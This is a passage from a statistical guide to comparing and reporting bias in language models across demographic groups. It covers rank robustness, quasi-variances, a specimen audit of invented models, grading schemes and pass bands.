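**Proof for the mean absolute contrast.** If the reference group is *r*, then |*xᵢ* − *xᵣ*| ≥ |*yᵢ* − *yᵣ*| for every group *i*, so X's mean absolute contrast is at least as large as Y's.

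The same argument applies to the mean difference over all pairs and the variance between groups, since both depend only on the sizes of the gaps. The condition is also necessary for the range, because a subset can consist of just two groups. If Y has a larger gap between some pair of groups, Y has the larger range for the subset containing only that pair.

The result does not apply to the impact ratio, because that ratio divides by a selection rate. It also does not apply to the mean contrast with the most favoured group, because that group can differ between models. Suppose model X scores three groups 60, 60 and 50, and model Y scores them 50, 50 and 60. The gap between any two groups is the same size in both models, but the mean contrast is 5 points for X (the average of 0 and 10) and 10 points for Y.

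To include the neutral prompt, the auditor treats it as one more group. These are the gaps for the invented models A, B and C:

| Gap between | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| White and Hispanic | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Black and Hispanic | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Neutral and white | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Neutral and Black | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Neutral and Hispanic | 6 | 0 | 4 |

In the first three rows, A's gap is never larger than B's or C's. A is therefore the least biased model, or tied for least biased, whichever named groups the auditor includes and whichever one is the reference. B and C can't be ranked against each other, because B has the larger gap between white and Black applicants and C has the larger gap in the other two rows. Once the neutral prompt is included, A can't be ranked against either of them. The auditor can say that A treats the named groups most alike, but not that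 it is the least biased under every baseline.

The condition is harder to meet with more groups. Six groups and a neutral prompt have 21 pairwise gaps, and a single exception violates the condition. The auditor then has to check each combination on their list individually, though the order of the models may still hold in all of them.

In practice, gaps are estimated from data, and noise inflates their absolute size, so a model with erratic answers can appear to have the larger gap for every pair of groups. Two models' true gaps may also be equal, in which case no amount of data could show that one is at least as large as the other. Allowing a small margin solves this second problem. If none of X's gaps is more than 1 point smaller than Y's, the same proof shows that X's range and mean absolute contrast are at most 1 point lower than Y's. The auditor can test whether the data rule out a shortfall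 of more than 1 point for every pair of groups.

### The same test for category weights

A similar condition applies when the score is a weighted average of categories, as in the police dispatch audit. *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* (Foster, McGillivray and Seth, 2012) proves that one item scores at least as high as another under every set of weights if and only if it scores at least as high in every category. Weights can't be negative, so an item that meets this condition can't have a lower total. If it scores lower in even one category, putting all the weight on that category gives it the lower total.

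This test ranks DeepSeek as more biased than Llama because DeepSeek scores higher in every category, but it can't order DeepSeek and Claude. It can't order Claude and UI-TARS either, because UI-TARS scores higher on race. It orders all the other pairs among these four models.

Allowing every possible weight is a severe test, since few people would base the whole score on one category. Foster and colleagues also measure how much the weights can change before an order reverses. The auditor keeps a share 1 − ε of the original weights, and a critic assigns the remaining share ε to any category. With equal weights, DeepSeek scores 0.048 higher than Claude. The critic's best choice is religion, where Claude is 0.066 ahead. The two models tie when

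(1 − ε) × 0.048 = ε × 0.066

which gives ε = 0.42, equivalent to the 61% weight on religion calculated earlier. For Claude and UI-TARS, ε is only 0.32, even though the gap between their overall scores is slightly larger. Claude's lead over UI-TARS is therefore more sensitive to the weights than DeepSeek's lead over Claude.

Comparisons that look secure may fail this kind of check. The United Nations' Human Development Index combines measures of health, education and living standards. Seth and McGillivray (2016), in *Composite Indices, Alternative Weights, and Comparison Robustness*, found that more than two-thirds of countries' improvements on the index between 1980 and 2013 did not hold across the set of alternative weights they chose.

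None of these calculations allows for sampling error, which is probably large in the dispatch audit. Six of the 15 calls described violence in progress, and Guey and colleagues found almost no difference between the two versions of those calls for any model. The average shift was 0.015 levels, compared with 0.207 for the other nine. The ranking therefore depends mainly on nine calls, three in each category, and repeating each one 30 times doesn't make up for having so few. DeepSeek's lead over Llama is wide in all three categories, but an auditor would need many more ambiguous calls to say how reliable it is.

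### Keeping the list of choices honest

Running many combinations gives the auditor more results to choose from, which is one objection to doing it. A consultant who wants model A to win could run all 16 and publish only the one that favours it. But Short and colleagues point out that a single published analysis has the same problem, and that it is harder to see there because readers can't tell how many alternatives the analyst could have used. Registering one analysis in advance prevents the analyst from switching later, but doesn't show whether the result depends on that choice.

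The fourth step removes much of the temptation, because adding a combination can only remove a claim that one model is more biased than another, never create one. An auditor could still cheat by leaving out a combination that reverses a favoured result, or by adding a strange one to remove an unwelcome result. The auditor should therefore publish the list of combinations, with reasons, before collecting the answers, and afterwards report every combination on it.

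A long enough list of alternatives can make any ranking look unstable. Foster and colleagues note that the more sets of weights an analyst allows, the fewer comparisons hold under all of them. In *A traveler's guide to the multiverse*, Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) suggest sorting choices by whether the alternatives are equivalent, not equivalent, or uncertain, and treating the uncertain ones as exploratory.

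Two rewordings of the same instruction are roughly equivalent, so if two models' ranking reverses between them, that is a sign that the ranking is unreliable. A reversal when the baseline changes from the neutral prompt to white men may reflect a real difference between the models, because comparisons with the two baselines measure different things. It is often uncertain whether a name and an explicit label are equivalent cues.

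The warehouse auditor should therefore apply the fourth step separately to the 4 combinations that use the unnamed résumé and the 12 that compare the named groups with one another. A model could then rank as clearly less biased on one set even if it ranks last on the other. The reversals in *BiAxisBias* also need separate analysis, because choosing the more natural of two sentences is a different task from answering a question about a person. A model may really be more biased than another on one task and less biased on the other.

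## Reporting the comparison

A report should give the mean for every group and for the neutral prompt, so readers can calculate contrasts with whichever baseline they prefer. Johfre (2021) notes that analysts usually regard categories such as male and female as symmetric, yet present results as contrasts with a single reference category, as an audit does when it reports only contrasts with white men.

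| What to publish | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| Each model's mean for every group and for the neutral prompt | Calculate any signed contrast |
| Numbers of résumés, names per group and calls per version | Judge the real sample size |
| Variance across repeated calls | Separate a model's randomness from its treatment of groups |
| The score for every version of every résumé, or the covariances | Put an interval on any contrast |
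| Full prompts, settings, model versions and dates | Repeat the audit |
| The scheme for ordering candidates | Check for position effects |
| Every exclusion, with the reason | Check whether exclusions helped one model |

Individual scores are the most valuable item to report, because a summary can hide a mistake in the analysis. *AgentFairBench* publishes every decision, so anyone can recalculate its results without calling a model. An earlier version reported a nearly significant difference between groups (*p* = 0.063) in how often a model asked for more information. The code had kept only the last of several repeated calls, discarding two thirds of the main model's data. With every call included, the lowest *p*-value was 0.78.

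The same researchers disclosed that they had changed their planned correction for multiple tests. They changed which tests it counted after noticing that some used overlapping data. Four results remain statistically significant under the new rule, six under the original one and three under a stricter correction. Publishing all three numbers lets readers see how much the change mattered.

The report should also print the baseline in full. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) calls its baseline neutral but codes it as a young man who lives nearby, has no disability and does not have a North African name. A reader who saw only the word "neutral" would misunderstand every contrast. The researchers keep the résumés, prompts and code private, though they may share them on request.

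### Quasi-variances

Readers can calculate a contrast from the means alone, but not its uncertainty. Suppose a report uses white applicants as the baseline and gives one model's contrasts as −4.0 points for Black applicants (standard error 1.0) and −1.5 points for Hispanic applicants (standard error 1.2). The difference between Black and Hispanic applicants is 2.5 points, but its standard error also depends on the covariance of the two contrasts, which reports seldom give.

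A quasi-variance is a number for each group, chosen so that adding two groups' numbers gives the variance of the difference between them. Firth and de Menezes (2004), in *Quasi-variances*, recommend publishing these numbers so that later readers can test any contrast. With three groups, the calculation is exact. If *v* is the variance of the difference between two groups, the quasi-variance for white applicants is

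*q*(white) = ½ [*v*(white, Black) + *v*(white, Hispanic) − *v*(Black, Hispanic)]

and the other two follow the same pattern. Suppose the covariance in the example is 0.70. The variance of the difference between Black and Hispanic applicants is then 1.00 + 1.44 − 2 × 0.70 = 1.04, so *q*(white) = ½ (1.00 + 1.44 − 1.04) = 0.70.

| | Contrast with white applicants | Usual standard error | Quasi-variance |
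|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0 | None | 0.70 |
| Black | −4.0 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| Hispanic | −1.5 | 1.2 | 0.74 |

A reader can now compare Black and Hispanic applicants. The 2.5-point difference between them has a standard error of √(0.30 + 0.74) = 1.02, so it is about two and a half standard errors from zero. A reader who ignored the covariance would calculate a standard error of 1.56 and conclude that the difference could easily be chance.

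With more than three groups, quasi-variances are usually approximate. Firth (2000), in *QV Calculator*, chooses the values that keep the relative errors small. In an example with five types of cargo ship, the standard errors for all ten pairs were within 1% of the true values. In another, with four periods of construction, the errors reached 6.5%. The auditor should report the largest error. A quasi-variance can also be negative, which does no harm as long as the sums are accurate.

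Gayle and Lambert (2006) suspected that few British sociologists knew of quasi-variances because the papers on them were mathematical. Quasi-variances suit a matched audit well because they leave out the variation in quality that all versions of a résumé share. But they cover only comparisons within one model. Models that score the same résumés have correlated errors, so comparing their biases requires the individual scores or the covariances across models. Fourteen models with seven conditions each would need a table of 4,851 variances and covariances, so releasing a file of scores is simpler. Quasi-variances are most useful when the auditor can't release that file for privacy reasons.

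### A specimen report

This example covers three invented models, K, L and M, which scored résumés for the warehouse supervisor job from 0 to 100.

Each model scored 400 résumés in four versions, one without a name and the others with a name suggesting a white, Black or Hispanic applicant. The auditor used 100 names per group and averaged the scores from three calls for each version. Every call contained one résumé, so position could not affect the result. The auditor had written 406 résumés but dropped six for all three models because L refused to score at least one version of each. Replacing the name with an application number changed no model's mean score by more than 0.4 points.

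| Mean score | No name | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model K | 64.0 | 60.1 | 59.8 | 60.0 |
| Model L | 62.0 | 62.3 | 61.4 | 61.6 |
| Model M | 66.0 | 64.0 | 56.5 | 57.9 |

Every mean has a quasi-variance of 0.125, so the difference between any two means in the same row has a standard error of 0.5 and a 95% interval of about ±1 point.

Before collecting any answers, the auditor chose three bias scores: the mean absolute contrast with the unnamed résumé, the mean absolute contrast with white applicants, and the range over the named groups. Their noise floors are about 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The intervals below are adjusted for the three comparisons between models.

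| | Contrast with no name | Contrast with white applicants | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model K | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Model L | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Model M | 6.5 | 6.8 | 7.5 |
| M minus L | 6.1 (4.9 to 7.3) | 6.0 (4.6 to 7.4) | 6.6 (5.1 to 8.1) |
| M minus K | 2.5 (1.1 to 3.9) | 6.6 (5.4 to 7.8) | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.6) |
| K minus L | 3.6 (2.4 to 4.8) | −0.6 (−1.7 to 0.5) | −0.6 (−1.8 to 0.6) |

The auditor draws these conclusions:

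1. M is more biased than L on all three scores.
2. M is more biased than K on all three scores. This would not hold for white applicants alone, whom K marks down by 3.9 points compared with the unnamed résumé and M by 2.0.
3. K is more biased than L when the baseline is the unnamed résumé. The audit does not support this claim for any other baseline.
4. The auditor withdraws a claim from an earlier draft that K treats the named groups more equally than L. K has the lower scores, but both intervals include zero. Detecting a true difference of 0.6 points would take more than 2,000 résumés.

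### Wording the claims

People who quote a report usually drop the table, so each sentence should carry its own conditions.

| Weak wording | Better wording |
|---|---|
| M is the most biased model. | Of the three models tested on warehouse résumés, M differed most between white, Black and Hispanic applicants. Its range was 6.6 points larger than L's (5.1 to 8.1) and 7.2 larger than K's (5.8 to 8.6). |
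| K discriminates against Black applicants. | K scored Black applicants 4.2 points below unnamed ones (±1.0), and scored white and Hispanic applicants about as far below. |
| L is unbiased. | L's largest gap between named groups was 0.9 points and could plausibly be 1.9. The audit did not test age, religion or disability. |
| K is fairer than L. | The audit could not tell whether K or L treats the named groups more equally. K marked applicants down more for having a name, by 3.6 points (2.4 to 4.8). |

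Yashwant and colleagues always describe a gap as bias against the disadvantaged group, not favouritism towards the other, because the law and any remedy concern the people harmed. If a system shortlists 30% of one group and 20% of another, they would say it is biased against the second. This description doesn't show whether the system lowered the second group's rate or raised the first's. A developer needs to know that to fix the system, so the report should also show how each group's results differ from those for the neutral prompt.

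### Whether to publish a single score

Buyers weigh bias against price and accuracy, so they need a short answer about bias. Berrayana and colleagues argue that a model's rank matters more to buyers than its absolute score. A firm has to choose among the available models, and a score of 0.85 means little unless the firm knows the other models' scores.

A model's rank depends on the other models in the comparison, which may all be biased. *Relative Bias* (2025) builds this dependence into the score. A judge model grades each answer for bias from 1 to 10, and a model's score is the average distance between its grades and the mean of its peers' grades. Suppose four models get 8 on every question and a fifth gets 2. The fifth is 6 points from its peers, while each of the others is only 1.5 points from theirs. The fifth model therefore gets the highest relative bias score even though its answers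 are the least biased, because the method detects models that differ from their peers, whether or not they are more biased.

Ranks also magnify small differences in scores. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judge models, and 11 of them moved four or more places across three benchmarks. Where scores were close, tiny differences changed the rank a lot. Bias scores can be just as close. For example, seven models tie for first place on *FairFund-Bench*.

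A single number can also hide what kind of bias it measures. Czarnowska and colleagues describe a version of the background comparison that keeps a separate result for each group instead of averaging them. Averaging can lose important detail, as in the composite risk score that Yashwant and colleagues calculate. They marked each of 90 evaluations "pass", "investigate" or "fail", with a fail counting three times as much as an investigate. Four "investigate" results and no fails gave a risk of 4/270, or 1.5%, which was labelled low. But three of those four results concerned how well the system ranked qualified candidates, and one of those three was for the baseline itself. Seven of the 90 evaluations compared the baseline with itself and could not fail.

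*AgentFairBench* calculates a composite score but always shows it next to its parts. It also keeps hiring, lending and medical triage separate, because a point on a hiring scale and a level of medical urgency don't represent the same harm. Buyers get a short answer for each task and can see what produced it. The composite still implies a ranking of models that the data may not be able to distinguish, a problem that grades address.

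### Grades for employers

The grades in *A Discrimination Report Card* come from the experiment with more than 83,000 applications to American employers. Kline, Rose and Walters sampled up to 125 jobs at each of 108 companies and tried to send each job four pairs of applications, each pair with one white and one Black name. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, they had reported that Black names reduced the chance of a response by 2.1 percentage points on average, and that this reduction had a standard deviation of 1.9 points across companies.

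"A Discrimination Report Card" left out 11 companies with too few responses or jobs and measured the proportional gap at the other 97. The average gap and the average standard error were both about 10%, so a ranking by raw gaps would have contained many mistakes.

They treat each pair of companies as a bet. Putting the pair in the right order earns λ points, putting it in the wrong order costs 1 point, and giving both companies the same grade earns nothing. If π is the probability that the first company is more biased, grading it as worse earns on average

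λπ − (1 − π)

which is positive when π is greater than 1/(1 + λ). They set λ at 0.25, so a mistake costs four times as much as a correct ordering earns. A pair considered alone then gets different grades only if the probability is above 80%. They estimate the probabilities by combining each company's result with the spread of gaps across all the companies.

Pairwise bets can contradict one another. Suppose company A is more biased than B with probability 76%, B more than C with probability 76%, and A more than C with probability 92%. The rule then ties A with B and B with C but separates A from C, which no set of grades can do. The procedure therefore looks for the consistent set of grades with the highest total payoff.

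| | Grades | Pairs in the wrong order | Rank correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | 97 | 27% | 0.46 |
| Three grades | 3 | 3.9% | 0.21 |
| Full ranking, using industry | 97 | 20% | 0.59 |
| Four grades, using industry | 4 | 5.6% | 0.46 |

These figures are the researchers' estimates, since nobody knows the true order. The three grades avoid most mistakes largely because they leave most companies unordered relative to each other. Two companies get the worst grade, 14 the best and 81 the middle one, so about 72% of pairs are tied. About one in seven of the remaining pairs is probably in the wrong order, compared with 3.9% of all pairs. Comparisons between the best and worst grades are much more reliable, with fewer than 1% likely to be wrong. The average estimated gap was 24% for companies with the worst grade and 3% for those with the best.

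Adding information about each company's industry produces four grades that are as informative as the full ranking without industry and contain far fewer mistakes. But it can be unfair to individual companies. Disney slightly favoured Black applicants in the data, though with a large standard error, and still got the worst grade because its jobs were in a retail category with large racial gaps. Grading a language model partly on results from other models by the same developer could be unfair in the same way.

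The tiers in the previous section group models with overlapping rank intervals, whereas these grades set an explicit penalty for a wrong ordering. A buyer who would lose little from a mistake can choose a higher λ and get more grades. The method needs enough models to estimate how bias varies among them, so three would be too few. It also needs a separate card for each baseline. The 80% threshold is more lenient than the test in the specimen report. A difference of 1.2 standard errors, like the one between K's and L's ranges, corresponds to a probability of about 89% that K's range is smaller, if nothing else is known. That may be enough to prefer K, but it does not establish that K treats the groups more equally.

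### When to add a pass band

A pass band is a range of effects that the auditor considers too small to matter. The auditor should use one alongside a significance test when the sample is so large that trivial effects can be significant, or so small that chance can produce an effect that looks serious.

A difference in scores can be statistically significant but too small to fail a bias test, as in the applicant-tracking study by Yashwant and colleagues. They tested 100 candidates for each of five jobs, using a system that scores how closely a résumé matches a job description. One altered version, which presented each candidate as an older woman with a disability, raised the mean score by 0.0074 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 500 pairs, this difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.0032 after correction), but it was well inside the ±0.02 range that they counted as a pass.

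But that band is hard to interpret, because applicants are affected by their place on the shortlist, not by the similarity score. The same version moved candidates an average of 5.3 places in lists of 100 and replaced 16% of those in the top ten. It still passed the shortlist test, which allows 5% of all candidates to move on or off the shortlist. Because only a tenth of the candidates are shortlisted, a 5% band would let a quarter of the shortlist be replaced. An auditor should therefore work out how a band would affect decisions before adopting it.

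Some of this movement may be unrelated to demographic groups. Each of the nine altered versions moved candidates by 4.3 to 5.3 places on average, including the one that changed the mean score least. The study had no paraphrase control, so it can't show how far rewording alone would have moved them.

The four-fifths rule can cause the opposite problem, because it limits the size of a disparity without accounting for chance. In one *AgentFairBench* hiring test, Sonnet selected 50.0% of the versions with white men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names. The impact ratio was 0.77, below the 0.8 threshold, but the test used only 24 profiles. The disparity may not be noise, since a separate test of Sonnet's scores did find a consistent difference between the groups, but the ratio alone could not have shown this.

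Comparing the whole confidence interval with the band deals with both problems. As in an equivalence test, an effect passes if its interval is entirely inside the band, fails if the interval is entirely outside, and is otherwise unresolved. In the specimen report, L's 0.9-point gap between white and Black applicants has an interval from −0.1 to 1.9. That gap passes with a band of ±2 points but is unresolved with a band of ±1, while M's 7.5-point gap fails with either.

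The verdict can therefore depend on the band, so the auditor should choose the band before seeing the results. Yashwant and colleagues warn against "threshold-shopping", or adjusting the limits until the desired result appears. They also allow a second, wider band of ±0.04 for executives, if the report always shows both. This seems risky, because whoever writes the executive summary is likely to keep only the more reassuring one.

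### Questions to ask about someone else's ranking

- **What is the baseline?** Be suspicious if the report calls it neutral but doesn't print the prompt.
- **Which groups produce the score?** A single total with no signed result for each group may hide a severe bias against one of them.
- **Do the counts add up?** Multiply the cases by the versions and the repeated calls. If the report has fewer answers than that and lists no exclusions, some data are missing.
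- **Does the noise floor match the score?** A range over six groups next to the difference between two identical runs will suggest bias where there is none.
- **How much does an ordinary edit change the result?** If every group cue moves the results by about the same amount, the model may be reacting to the editing.
- **Did every group appear equally often in every position?** If the report describes a list of candidates but not how the auditor ordered it, the apparent bias may be a position effect.
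- **Can the data separate neighbouring models?** Ranks without intervals, or different ranks for scores that differ only in the second decimal place, suggest that nobody checked.
- **When did the auditor choose the groups, weights and pass bands?** Look for a dated plan. A threshold just beyond the result of a favoured model is a bad sign.
- **Who ran the tests?** *AgentFairBench* labels entries according to whether its maintainers reran the model, checked only the saved answers, or checked nothing, and it puts its own results in the last category. A ranking that mixes developers' figures with independent ones and doesn't label them may be comparing different tests.
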